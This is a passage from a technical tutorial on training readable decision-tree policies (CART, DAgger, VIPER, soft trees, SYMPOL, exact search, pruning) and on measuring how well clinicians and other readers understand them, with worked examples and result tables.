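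Medical records can also require too many curves. Four are enough when a choice can have only four outcomes. The Alzheimer's data has 12 combinations of dementia rating and scan result, so it might need 12 curves, which a reader could still study with some effort. An arthritis visit has 33 variables, with far too many combinations to plot, even if one or two numbers can summarise the history.

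## Training the readable policy

Decision trees are harder to train than neural networks, which learn by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every number in the model slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss. In a tree, such small changes often have no effect on the loss. If a node tests whether a patient's temperature is above 38.0, moving the threshold to 38.01 usually sends every patient down the same branch as before, so the loss stays the same and gradient descent has no direction to follow. The node also can't switch gradually from testing temperature to testing another variable.

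Builders can train a readable tree in four main ways. They can grow it from records one split at a time, grow it from the outputs of a trained neural network, train a soft tree and then simplify it, or optimise the readable tree directly.

### Growing a tree from records

The simplest method is behaviour cloning with a greedy tree learner such as CART. It needs only recorded observations and actions, so it works with almost any clinical data set.

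1. For every variable and threshold, divide the records into two groups and measure how mixed the actions are in each.
2. Keep the split that leaves the groups least mixed.
3. Repeat within each group until the tree reaches a limit on its depth or on the size of its leaves.
4. Give each leaf the action frequencies of the records that reach it.

The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. For a yes-or-no action it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" in the group. It is 0 when all the actions agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. The ten visits scored by hand earlier include four scans, so their impurity is 0.48 before any split. CART would compare two ways of dividing them.

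| First question | Impurity of each group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Any impairment? | 0.375 for 4 normal visits, 0.5 for 6 others | 0.45 |
| Dementia? | 0 for 2 dementia visits, 0.5 for 8 others | 0.40 |

CART splits on dementia first, then separates normal from questionable ratings, which lowers the average to 0.30. The leaves give scan probabilities of 0.25 for normal, 0.75 for questionable and 0 for dementia. The dementia probability comes from only two visits, and a single scan for a dementia patient in new data would make the logarithmic loss infinite. A minimum leaf size helps prevent this.

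CART never revises a split, so it can miss a good tree whose first split looks unhelpful on its own, as in the two-sign rule. This may matter little on real records. When Pace and colleagues trained trees without history on the Alzheimer's data, CART reached an accuracy of 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.50, while a soft tree simplified after training reached 0.73 and 0.52. They suggest that soft trees overfit less on a few thousand patients because every record helps to train every node, whereas each lower node of a CART tree learns from only a few records. But the two AUROCs are within each other's margin of error, and both are close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

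### Copying a network's actions

When the demonstrator is a neural network, called the teacher, a builder can generate as many records as the tree needs. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), CART learned from 100,000 of the teacher's decisions, each with 50 input variables. The trees had about 1,800 leaves per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. More records reduce estimation error, but they also let CART keep splitting long after the tree is too large to read.

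Cloning has a second weakness when the tree has to act for itself, because its mistakes can lead to situations that the teacher never reached. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects the missing examples:

1. Run the teacher, record its situations and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree in the simulator and record the situations it reaches.
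3. Label each of these situations with the action the teacher would take there.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that does best in separate tests.

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods by average reward on six simulated tasks.

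| Task | Cloned tree | DAgger tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 155 | 777 | 1,000 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −286 | 185 | 299 |
| Keeping in lane | −359 | 395 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring road | 123 | 122 | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 503 | 1,249 | 1,012 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 831 | 1,114 | 1,104 |

On five tasks, DAgger's trees did far better than the cloned trees, with 16 to 32 leaves compared with 256. The cloned trees therefore failed mainly because they had learned from the wrong situations, rather than because of the limits of decision trees.

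### Weighting the costly mistakes

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, although some barely reduce the reward and others lose all of it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* illustrates this with an agent in a corridor. The best plan is to walk left and turn down through a side exit just before the end, for a reward of, say, 30. Walking right all the way earns 29.5, and walking left past the exit earns nothing. With ten moves in each direction, always going left matches the teacher on nine of ten moves but earns 0, while always going right matches on one and earns 29.5.

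Q-DAgger and VIPER use more of what the teacher has learned. Many trained networks estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the teacher's policy afterwards. V(*s*) is the same total when the teacher chooses the first action too. The cost of a tree's action is V(*s*) − Q(*s*, tree's action). Q-DAgger replaces this with a weight that doesn't depend on the tree:

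weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min_*a* Q(*s*, *a*)

This is the cost of the worst possible action. Suppose a game has three actions, with these invented values:

| Situation | Teacher's action | Second best | Worst | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far from the paddle | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Ball about to pass the paddle | 10 | 9.7 | 4 | 6 |

VIPER follows DAgger's loop, but before fitting each tree it resamples all the examples with probability proportional to their weights. An example of the second situation is 30 times as likely to be drawn as one of the first. CART needs no changes. The weight is crude, since choosing the second-best action in the second situation would lose only 0.3. Weighting also distorts the action frequencies in the leaves, and a VIPER tree may match fewer of the teacher's actions overall because it concentrates on the ones that matter most.

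A theoretical argument supports the weights. If a policy makes mistakes at a rate ε over *T* steps, and each mistake loses at most *u* in reward, DAgger's guarantee limits the total lost reward to roughly *u* × *T* × ε. When a mistake can forfeit all later reward, *u* can be as large as *T*, so the limit grows with the square of the episode's length. Q-DAgger's limit is roughly *T* times its weighted error, which stays small if the policy is accurate where mistakes lose the most reward. Both guarantees assume a convex loss function, which trees don't have, so neither covers VIPER.

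The experimental evidence for VIPER comes mainly from the video game Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs.

| Reward (maximum 21) | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that a simpler version of DAgger did about as well as VIPER when the trees had to be small, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats that finding. When a teacher has no Q-values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities, which measures how confident the network is and may be a poor guide to how serious a mistake would be.

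*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies a more recent variant to deciding when an overloaded language-model service should answer some requests at lower quality. A computer has already solved this problem, so the best action is known for every combination of time, load and request type, and the tree doesn't have to be run to collect examples. Training minimizes how much worse the tree's chosen actions are than the best ones, weighted by how often each situation occurs. This avoids VIPER's worst-case assumption, but it requires a complete solution, which few builders have.

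DAgger and VIPER need a simulator and a teacher they can query in any situation. The method in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) avoids repeated queries by collecting the teacher's decisions and Q-values once. It then fits a weighted sum to favour actions with high Q-values and keep the action probabilities close to the teacher's. On a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of them equivalent, adding the Q-value aim raised the average reward and made results more consistent. On Mountain Car, where small errors matter less, plain cloning was enough. The method still needs Q-values, which doctors' records don't contain, and it learns only from situations the teacher reached.

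A small tree can't express a complicated policy, even with a good teacher and unlimited examples. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned about as much reward as their teachers on most tasks but much less on two simulated walking and running robots, probably because of the limit on leaves. An earlier tree trained with VIPER came close to its teacher network on the running robot, with a reward of 4,014 against 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

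### What simplifying a soft tree costs

A soft tree's output has no sudden jumps, so gradient descent can train it on clinical records or on reward from a simulator. The difficult part is simplifying the trained tree for readers.

A simplified POETREE node adds the history's contribution to its constant and gives a yes-or-no answer based only on the variable with the largest weight. Suppose a node in a policy for antibiotics has this score, with both measurements scaled from 0 to 1:

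score = −2.4 + 0.8 × history + 2.5 × temperature + 2.0 × white-cell count

For a patient with a history value of 0.5, the constant becomes −2.4 + 0.4 = −2.0. Temperature has the larger weight, so the readable test is 2.5 × temperature − 2.0 > 0, or "is temperature above 0.8?"

If the patient's temperature is 0.6 and white-cell count is 0.7, the soft node's score is −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.4 = 0.9, and the patient goes right with probability 0.71. The readable test sends the same patient left because it omits the white-cell count, which contributed nearly as much to the score as temperature.

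One remedy is to replace the missing variable with a typical or predicted value. If the model predicted a white-cell count of 0.5, the constant would rise to −1.0 and the threshold would fall to 0.4, so the patient would go right again. POETREE already predicts each patient's next observations, so Pace and colleagues could test this remedy.

| Version of the tree | Accuracy, Alzheimer's scans | Accuracy, antibiotics |
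|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| One variable per node | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| The same, with predicted values for the dropped variables | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| The same, with true values for the dropped variables | 76.9% | 77.8% |

The conversion loss is 2.9 points for scans and 4.0 for antibiotics, and predicted values recover little of it. The tree in the last row is no easier to read than the soft tree, but it helps explain the loss. With the true values restored, each node again uses all its variables and differs from the soft node only in that it sends each case down a single branch. The remaining shortfall, 0.7 points for scans and 2.1 for antibiotics, therefore probably comes from the hard branches. For example, a soft node may send 45% of a case to a leaf on the left and 55% to the right, where another node divides it into 30% and 25%. A person who follows the more likely branch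 goes right and misses the most probable leaf, which is on the left.

The loss also changes how POETREE compares with a black box. Its headline AUROC for Alzheimer's scans is 0.62, against 0.59 for a recurrent network, but an appendix shows that this score belongs to the soft tree, which is hard to read. After simplification the tree scores 0.59, the same as the recurrent network. The figures that readers are most likely to quote therefore combine the soft tree's accuracy with the simplified tree's readability. Reports on soft trees should give the score of the version that people will see.

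A sparsity penalty during training can prepare a tree for simplification. It adds the sizes of all the weights to the loss, which pushes the less useful weights towards zero, so less is lost when the builder drops them. On simulated patients with 15 variables, a penalty lowered the soft tree's accuracy by 0.7% and raised the readable tree's by 5%. On the Alzheimer's data, Pace and colleagues increased the penalty during training until the two trees performed equally well, but both had an AUROC of only 0.52, no better than the simplified tree without history. A small conversion loss is therefore useful only if the soft tree is accurate.

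Pace and colleagues also tried making the nodes more readable from the start. Each node gave every variable its own soft threshold and sent a case down the right-hand branch only if it passed all of them. This version reached an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the tree simplified after training. They think that weighing several variables gives the tree more freedom early in training, when it is shallow and no single variable separates the cases well.

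Converting a soft tree into a simpler one can severely reduce an agent's performance. Paleja and colleagues trained a soft tree that balanced a pole perfectly, with a reward of 1,000, but the simplified tree scored 5. When a clinical policy is scored on old records, a wrong branch affects only one prediction because the records are fixed, whereas a wrong action in a simulator also changes the situations the agent encounters afterward.

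### Training the tree people will read

Simplifying during training exposes these errors while training can still correct them. Paleja and colleagues did this with Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, which output numbers such as a steering angle. Every time the tree acts, it keeps only the largest weight at each node and takes one branch. In the antibiotics example, the tree would also send the patient left during training, so the loss would include the resulting mistake.

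The straight-through trick restores the missing gradient by using the hard decision to calculate the output and a smooth substitute to calculate the update. Suppose a node tests whether *x* is above a threshold of 0.5, and *x* is 0.6. The soft score σ(0.6 − 0.5) is 0.525, which rounds to 1, or yes. Moving the threshold slightly wouldn't change that answer, so the true gradient is zero. The training algorithm ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ with respect to the threshold, which is −0.525 × 0.475 = −0.25. This allows training to adjust the threshold, although the update is only an approximation.

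Each leaf of a continuous control tree can hold either a fixed output or a short weighted sum.

| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree, simplified | Control tree, fixed outputs | Control tree, two variables per sum | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 5 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 226 | −452 | 192 | 258 | 299 |
| Keeping in lane | 465 | −43,526 | 374 | 459 | 478 |
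| Single-lane ring road | 121 | 68 | 121 | 122 | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,248 | 665 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,012 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,033 | 323 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,104 |

The control trees avoid the collapse that follows simplification. With 4 to 16 leaves, each containing a short sum, they come close to the large network or beat it. Paleja and colleagues report a 33% advantage over neural networks on the multi-lane road. That figure seems to be relative to the average of three networks, two of which scored poorly and varied a lot between runs. The best of the three scored 1,240, only 3% below the control tree's score.

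The results were much closer in the comparison with DAgger. Control trees with fixed outputs did clearly better than DAgger on the pole task and worse on the figure-of-eight road, with small differences elsewhere. So the large gains over simplified soft trees don't show that direct training works better than carefully copying a good network.

Marton and colleagues used the straight-through trick for ordinary axis-aligned trees. In their method, SYMPOL, a tree replaces the neural network that chooses actions in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm still uses a black-box network to estimate future reward, but only during training. Changing a split near the top of a tree can redirect most cases at once, so to keep training stable, SYMPOL collects more experience before each update as training goes on.

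| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
| Soft tree, simplified | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Tree copied from the network, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, against 292 for the copied trees. The simplified soft trees had only 17 nodes. Marton and colleagues chose the soft trees' settings by their reward before simplification, which puts the simplified versions at a disadvantage.

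Marton and colleagues say SYMPOL has no "information loss", meaning that the tree people read is the tree that training produced. It still does much worse than a neural network on some tasks, such as Lunar Lander and Pendulum. They note that such trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. In grid worlds, where an input might record whether there is lava straight ahead, SYMPOL did about as well as the network or better. On one lava course it scored 0.953, compared with the network's 0.760.

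Reading the trained tree helped reveal a flaw in another grid world. The SYMPOL agent reliably reached the goal, but its tree showed that it followed the wall and avoided lava without looking for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree solved the task. The neural network had the same flaw, which would have been harder to notice in the network.

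Direct training also works for policies that aren't trees. In *SMOSE* (2025), Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues trained eight weighted-sum controllers together with a router, another set of weighted sums that chooses one controller at each step. On a walking robot, the policy scored 4,224, compared with 4,358 for a neural network with about 73,000 parameters. But each decision uses 360 numbers, too many to follow comfortably. Vincze and colleagues explained the router by fitting small decision trees to its choices after training, so this part of the explanation is again an approximation.

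### Searching for the best tree

If the problem is small enough, a builder can search for the best tree of a given size without using gradients. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer introduced OMDT, which turns the task into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For instance, one unknown is 1 if a node tests a particular variable and 0 if it doesn't. A solver looks for the tree with the highest expected reward. The builder has to list every possible state and give the probability of each outcome of each action, which is feasible for a board game but not for a hospital patient.

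A small tree trained to copy a teacher can use up its few leaves on situations where the teacher's choice hardly matters. Searching directly for the tree that earns the most reward avoids this. In the corridor example, a tree with one leaf can choose only one direction. The tree that copies most of the teacher's moves always goes left and earns nothing, while the tree with the highest reward goes right and earns 29.5. Vos and Verwer found that VIPER's trees weren't the best possible for their size.

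OMDT becomes slow as problems grow. According to *SPOT*, it could handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, and in tic-tac-toe it needed hours to beat VIPER. SPOT, introduced in October 2025, breaks the work into rounds. In each round, it estimates the future reward from every state under the current tree, then searches for a tree that chooses better actions given those estimates.

SPOT's search discards whole groups of trees at a time. For each group, it calculates an upper limit, which is the score the group could reach using a different tree in each state. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.80. If a group's limit is 0.78, no single tree in the group can beat 0.80, and the search can skip them all. The limit is quick to calculate because SPOT treats each state separately.

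On nine problems with up to about 8,000 states, SPOT and OMDT each had an hour to find a tree of depth 3. SPOT did better on five and worse on four. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes sometimes helped a lot, raising the score on one network-protocol problem from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64. But starting this way lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.65 on a problem in which a tiger chases an antelope. SPOT's largest percentage gains are misleading because several of the scores it improved on were close to zero.

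SPOT is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if some tree of the chosen size can express that policy. In the experiments, each round was limited to five minutes and could change only about half of the tree's settings, so the resulting trees are good but not provably optimal. The main comparison is only with OMDT, so it doesn't show how SPOT would compare with simplified soft trees or neural networks.

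### Which part of the gap remains

A training method can reduce the other sources of loss, but it can't make up for a form that doesn't suit the rule, such as an axis-aligned tree for the diagonal rule.

| Training method | What it needs | What it removes | What can remain, besides the limits of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree from records | Observations and actions | Conversion loss, since the tree is readable from the start | Poor early splits, missing history, and overfitting in small leaves |
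| DAgger or VIPER | A simulator and a teacher that answers for any situation | Most of the loss from too few examples or the wrong ones | Poor early splits, and leaves spent on copying unimportant choices |
| Soft tree, then simplified | Records or a simulator | Dependence on greedy splits, and some missing history if the tree has a memory | Conversion loss |
| Hard tree trained with approximate gradients | A simulator, or records with a suitable loss | Conversion loss and greedy splitting | Good trees that the approximate updates miss |
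| Exact search | A complete model of a small problem | Conversion loss and, given enough time, all training loss | Errors in the model of the problem |

Doctors' records can't be used to run DAgger or VIPER, and they rarely support a complete model of how patients respond to treatment. Direct optimisation is still possible, because the straight-through trick can use the logarithmic loss instead of reward, and exact methods can find the tree that best fits a moderate number of records. The results for SYMPOL and the control trees come from simulators, where mistakes accumulate, so their advantage over simplified soft trees would probably be smaller on clinical data.

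A builder with clinical records can first train a greedy tree on good history features, then fit an optimised tree of the same size to the same inputs. If the optimised tree predicts new cases clearly better, greedy training was part of the problem. If it doesn't, but a neural network with the same inputs does, the tree probably needs more leaves, different variables or another form.

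## Setting the size and checking that people can read it

A tree with more leaves can express more rules, but it takes longer to read. Nobody knows the best size in advance, but a builder can fit trees of several sizes and plot their scores to see how much accuracy the extra leaves add.

### Drawing the curve

1. Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups, keeping all of a patient's visits in the same group.
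2. Fit trees with up to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 leaves to the training records.
3. Score each tree on the validation records, and repeat the process on several random splits.
4. Plot the average score against the number of leaves, along with its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance.
5. Add a horizontal line for the best black box and another for a trivial rule, such as repeating the last action.
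6. Choose a size, then score that tree once on the test records.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Leaves | AUROC on training records | AUROC on validation records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.780 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.830 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.855 |
| 32 | 0.91 | 0.862 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.864 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.851 |

The training score keeps rising, but the validation score peaks at 64 leaves and then falls as the tree starts to fit noise. A common rule is to take the smallest tree whose validation score is within one standard error of the best. If the standard error is 0.01, any tree that scores at least 0.854 qualifies, so the builder would choose the one with 16 leaves.

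The rule is only a convention. If the 64-leaf tree beats the 16-leaf tree by about 0.009 on every split, the difference is probably real even though it is smaller than the standard error of either average. The builder then has to decide whether the gain is worth another 48 leaves, given what the policy is for.

Pace and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Alzheimer's data. Performance on the training set kept improving as their trees grew deeper, but test accuracy was best at an intermediate depth. Their training method produced trees with an average depth of 3.3, which fell to 2.4 when they halved the data. When the best tree is small, the reason may therefore be a lack of records rather than a simple rule that the doctors followed.

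Matsson and colleagues (2024) drew curves for arthritis treatment using four sets of inputs. A tree given only the previous treatment stopped growing at 5 to 10 leaves because it had nothing else to split on. A tree that also had the current observations and a summary of the history needed about 30 leaves to come close to its best score.

They scored these trees only at visits where the treatment changed. This matters because a tree that repeats the last treatment already does very well on the average visit. If all visits were scored, the results would probably barely improve after the first few leaves, and a builder might conclude that a tiny tree was enough. The number of actions also sets a minimum size. With eight possible treatments, a tree with fewer than eight leaves cannot make every treatment its top prediction.

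### Readable in name only

A person can follow a single path through a tree with 512 leaves, but understanding the whole policy is much harder. To find out whether a higher temperature ever makes the policy less likely to prescribe antibiotics, a doctor would have to compare the branches below every node that tests temperature, and there may be dozens. Reading every leaf, at ten seconds each, would take about 85 minutes, and few people would still remember the early leaves by the end.

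The leaves also become less reliable. If a tree with 512 leaves is trained on 3,000 recorded decisions, each leaf has about six on average. A doctor who finds a surprising leaf can't tell whether it reflects a real habit or a few unusual patients.

A tree with hundreds of leaves is therefore too large for a person to understand as a whole. It may still be useful, since software can check thousands of leaves for unsafe actions. A builder who calls a policy a decision tree should also report how many leaves it has.

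The number of leaves is only a rough guide to how readable a tree is. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic note that people may find a larger tree with clearer variables easier to read than a smaller one. For example, five tests of blood pressure and temperature are easier to follow than three tests of an unnamed ratio.

### Pruning a tree that is too large

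A builder can grow one large tree and remove parts of it instead of fitting many trees. Ringer and Tokic did this with trees that copied neural networks on ten simulated control tasks, allowing each tree up to 1,024 leaves. Trees tend to grow to their leaf limit, and the tree for balancing a pole grew far larger than the task required. On one version of Mountain Car, however, the tree never had more than 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

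The first simplification is to replace a node with a single leaf when both leaves below it give the same action. The agent then behaves exactly as before. If the policy predicts probabilities, however, merging leaves can lose information. For example, two leaves that give a scan probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 both predict a scan, but merging them replaces the two probabilities with one, which can worsen the Brier score.

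Ringer and Tokic then compared three ways of cutting further. One limits the tree's depth. Another turns a node into a leaf if the examples that reach it mostly agree on the action. The third, which they call DACP, takes account of how the agent uses the tree:

1. Run the policy and count how often the agent visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
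4. If the reward is too low, restore the batch, split it in half and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until no node can go without the reward falling too far.

Step 4 is necessary because some nodes that the agent rarely visits are essential. The lowest acceptable reward at each step is

min(max(last reward − Δ, floor), original reward − Δ)

where Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and the floor is 140. If the last accepted tree earned 180, the next one must earn at least 170. If pruning had raised the reward to 215, the next tree would need only 190, so a lucky result doesn't make the standard too strict. Several small losses can add up, however, and the final tree may earn as little as 140. The floor therefore matters more to the final policy than the loss allowed in one step.

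On most tasks, the reward changed little at first, then dropped sharply once the tree became too small. DACP did better than the other two methods on most tasks. In its last step, it reduced the pole-balancing tree from eight leaves to six without losing any reward. On a few tasks, such as Acrobot, pruning temporarily raised the reward, possibly because it removed overfitted branches.

The results for landing a spacecraft with continuous controls were less regular. The table shows some of the trees that DACP produced.

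| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree earned more reward than the 121-leaf tree, and a builder who had stopped at the first big drop would have missed it. The 32-leaf tree kept most of the original tree's reward with about 3% as many leaves.

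But scores varied widely from one landing to the next, so some of these differences may be chance. If each average came from 100 landings, the standard error would be about 9 for the tree with 32 leaves and 16 for the one with 31. The gap of 38 between them would then be only about twice its standard error. The best of many noisy results also tends to be a lucky one, so the chosen tree needs fresh trials before anyone quotes its score.

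DACP needs a simulator to measure the reward. With clinical records, a builder could use the logarithmic loss on validation patients instead, but this protects rare branches less. A branch for an unusual emergency might affect one decision in a thousand, so removing it would barely change the average loss. The builder should check the pruned tree separately on any rare group that matters.

### Forty thousand policies without a human reader

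Counting leaves doesn't help a builder choose between a tree and a weighted sum. Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that work for every form of policy and don't require expensive human studies. They distilled neural agents into about 40,000 policies of four types: linear rules, ordinary trees, oblique trees (whose nodes can combine variables in one test) and small neural networks.

The researchers rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measured how long a computer took to choose one action and the policy's size in bytes. The rewriting makes the comparison fairer because numerical software can multiply whole tables of numbers in a single instruction, which might otherwise make a network seem as quick to follow as a short list of tests.

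The two measures can favour different policies. Consider a task with eight inputs and four actions, like the standard spacecraft-landing task:

| Policy | What the full code contains | Work needed for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum for each action | 36 numbers | 32 multiplications |
| Balanced tree with 64 leaves | 63 tests and 64 actions | 6 tests |
| Network with two layers of four units | 76 numbers | 64 multiplications |

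The tree is the quickest to use but takes more space than the weighted sums. Someone checking one decision at a time may prefer the tree, while someone approving the whole policy may prefer the sums.

Kohler and colleagues found that no single form of policy gave the best trade-off between reward and readability on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, the spacecraft task, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game, even though they received a list of objects instead of raw images.

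The LunarLander result may be due to the need to balance speed, height and angle when landing, which a tree can only approximate in steps. In Pong, the paddle only has to move up, move down or stay still, so a tree with a few tests can do well. These explanations are guesses, and a builder with a new task would do better to try several forms of policy.

Of the task properties they examined, the number of input variables best predicted how hard a task was for the distilled policies. A large number of inputs is a useful warning sign, although tasks with many inputs, such as controlling a robot with many joints, tend to be harder in other ways too. Removing inputs the agent doesn't need may help as much as changing the form of the policy.

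Policies also did better when they were trained on situations the student itself had reached than when they were trained by plain cloning, which agrees with the driving and landing results in the previous section. A size curve drawn with cloned trees could therefore make it look as if a task needs hundreds of leaves when a few dozen would be enough with better examples.

Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they didn't test any readers themselves. Both measures count work, which is only part of understanding. Changing a variable's name from `x3` to `temperature` adds bytes but makes the code easier to read. A person with a calculator could do all 64 multiplications in the small network and get the right action without knowing why it was right, because the numbers in the middle layers don't stand for anything familiar.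 The measures are good for discarding policies that are plainly too large, but they are much weaker evidence that people can understand the rest.

### What clinicians preferred

The clinical studies did ask people to rate models, but only a small number of people. The five UK clinicians who rated the history models of Pace and colleagues also rated INTERPOLE and a recurrent network out of ten. They first saw a short presentation and didn't know which model the researchers had designed.

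| Model | Average score | What the clinicians saw |
|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | One small tree |
| POETREE | 8.3 | A simplified tree that changes with the patient's history |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | A triangle of beliefs, divided into regions for each action |
| Recurrent network | 0.3 | Tables of visits, with eight unlabelled numbers for the history |

The last column explains much of the gap between the recurrent network and the others. For a healthy patient at the first visit, the network's table gave the history as +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.0, +0.2, −0.1, +0.9 and −0.9. Clinicians could not be expected to make sense of these numbers. A fairer test of the network would have included the best available explanation of its predictions, such as a chart of how much each observation contributed. Pace and colleagues had produced an analysis of this kind, but they used the tables in the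 survey instead.

The clinicians rated POETREE's simplified tree, so their rating should be paired with that tree's AUROC of 0.59, not with the soft tree's 0.62, which appears beside it in the published results.

The tree without history got the highest rating, but it predicts the doctors' decisions little better than guessing. People can find a policy very easy to understand even when it leaves out most of what matters, so a readability score means little without the accuracy of the same version.

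The comments were more informative than the scores. The clinicians said the tree's flow chart resembled how they work, ruling out possibilities one after another. They found the history vector harder to interpret. They said of INTERPOLE that patients often fall on a continuum rather than into separate stages, and that it was unclear how an observation moved a patient to a new point in the triangle. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a more reliable survey would need more participants.

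Hüyük and colleagues had earlier surveyed nine clinicians from four countries about INTERPOLE, also without telling them which method was the researchers' own. In one question, the clinicians compared three ways of showing a patient's history: the latest action and observation, the complete record, and the path of beliefs INTERPOLE had estimated. All nine preferred the path of beliefs. In the other question, they compared two descriptions of the doctors' policy. Seven preferred INTERPOLE's decision boundaries, and two preferred a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome and leaves the reader to work out which actions follow.

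Seven out of nine is weak evidence by itself. If all nine had chosen at random, at least seven would have picked the decision boundaries about 9% of the time. The nine-to-none result is much less likely to be chance, but its meaning depends on the question. Each slide stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it most readily. The first hypothesis was that a scan had made a diagnosis of mild impairment more likely. That is a claim about changing beliefs, so a picture of changing beliefs has an obvious advantage in expressing it.

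One clinician chose the triangle but thought the hypothesis it clearly showed was false. In that clinician's view, the patient's worsening dementia rating had already revealed the condition, and doctors order these scans mainly to rule out other causes. Another clinician said the triangle was the clearest illustration but conveyed the least data. A third pointed out that doctors are more used to the complete record because it looks like the health records they work with.

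Neither survey included a question about what the policy would do for a new patient. The results show which displays a few clinicians liked after a short introduction, but not whether they understood the policy correctly, would notice a mistake in it, or would still prefer the same display after using it for a month. The INTERPOLE survey also didn't include a decision tree or a neural network, so it provides no evidence of how INTERPOLE compares with them.

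AI researchers have relied on opinions too. For *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper from Kohler's group, 19 AI experts looked at four Pong policies and said which they considered the most interpretable. They were told they only had to understand the principle of each policy, not read it carefully, so their answers concern how readable each type of policy looks to an expert.

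### Can people predict what the policy will do?

In a stronger test, people see a policy and a new situation, then predict which action the policy will take. Each prediction can be marked right or wrong, regardless of what the person thinks of the display.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) used this kind of task in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, with policies for balancing a pole on a cart. Participants received a decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which each "yes" leads straight to an action) or a small neural network, and worked out its action in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as more helpful than the network and worked faster with them. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

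This result is a reason for caution about the small network that did well on LunarLander, because a network can be compact by computational measures and still be slow for people to use. But the two studies used different tasks and networks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

People can also prefer a format that helps them less, so a survey of preferences alone can be misleading. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online tried to predict an agent's actions using a tree, a program or one of two written descriptions. People with the tree predicted significantly more actions correctly than people with either description, but participants rated one of the descriptions, called "modified text", as more useful than the tree.

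The best format also depended on the reader. Participants with little computer science experience predicted better with the modified text than with the tree or the program. Many doctors would belong to this group, although they may know decision trees from clinical guidelines. Results from programmers may therefore not apply to clinicians, or the reverse.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled agents for Ms. Pac-Man and other games into trees and weighted sums. They then asked fifty people to use a tree to predict which action the Ms. Pac-Man agent would take, and recorded their accuracy and response times. The task included no second model for comparison, so even a high score would not show that the tree was easier to understand than another form. It also would not show that people needed the tree, since anyone who knows the game might guess that the agent will run from a ghost.

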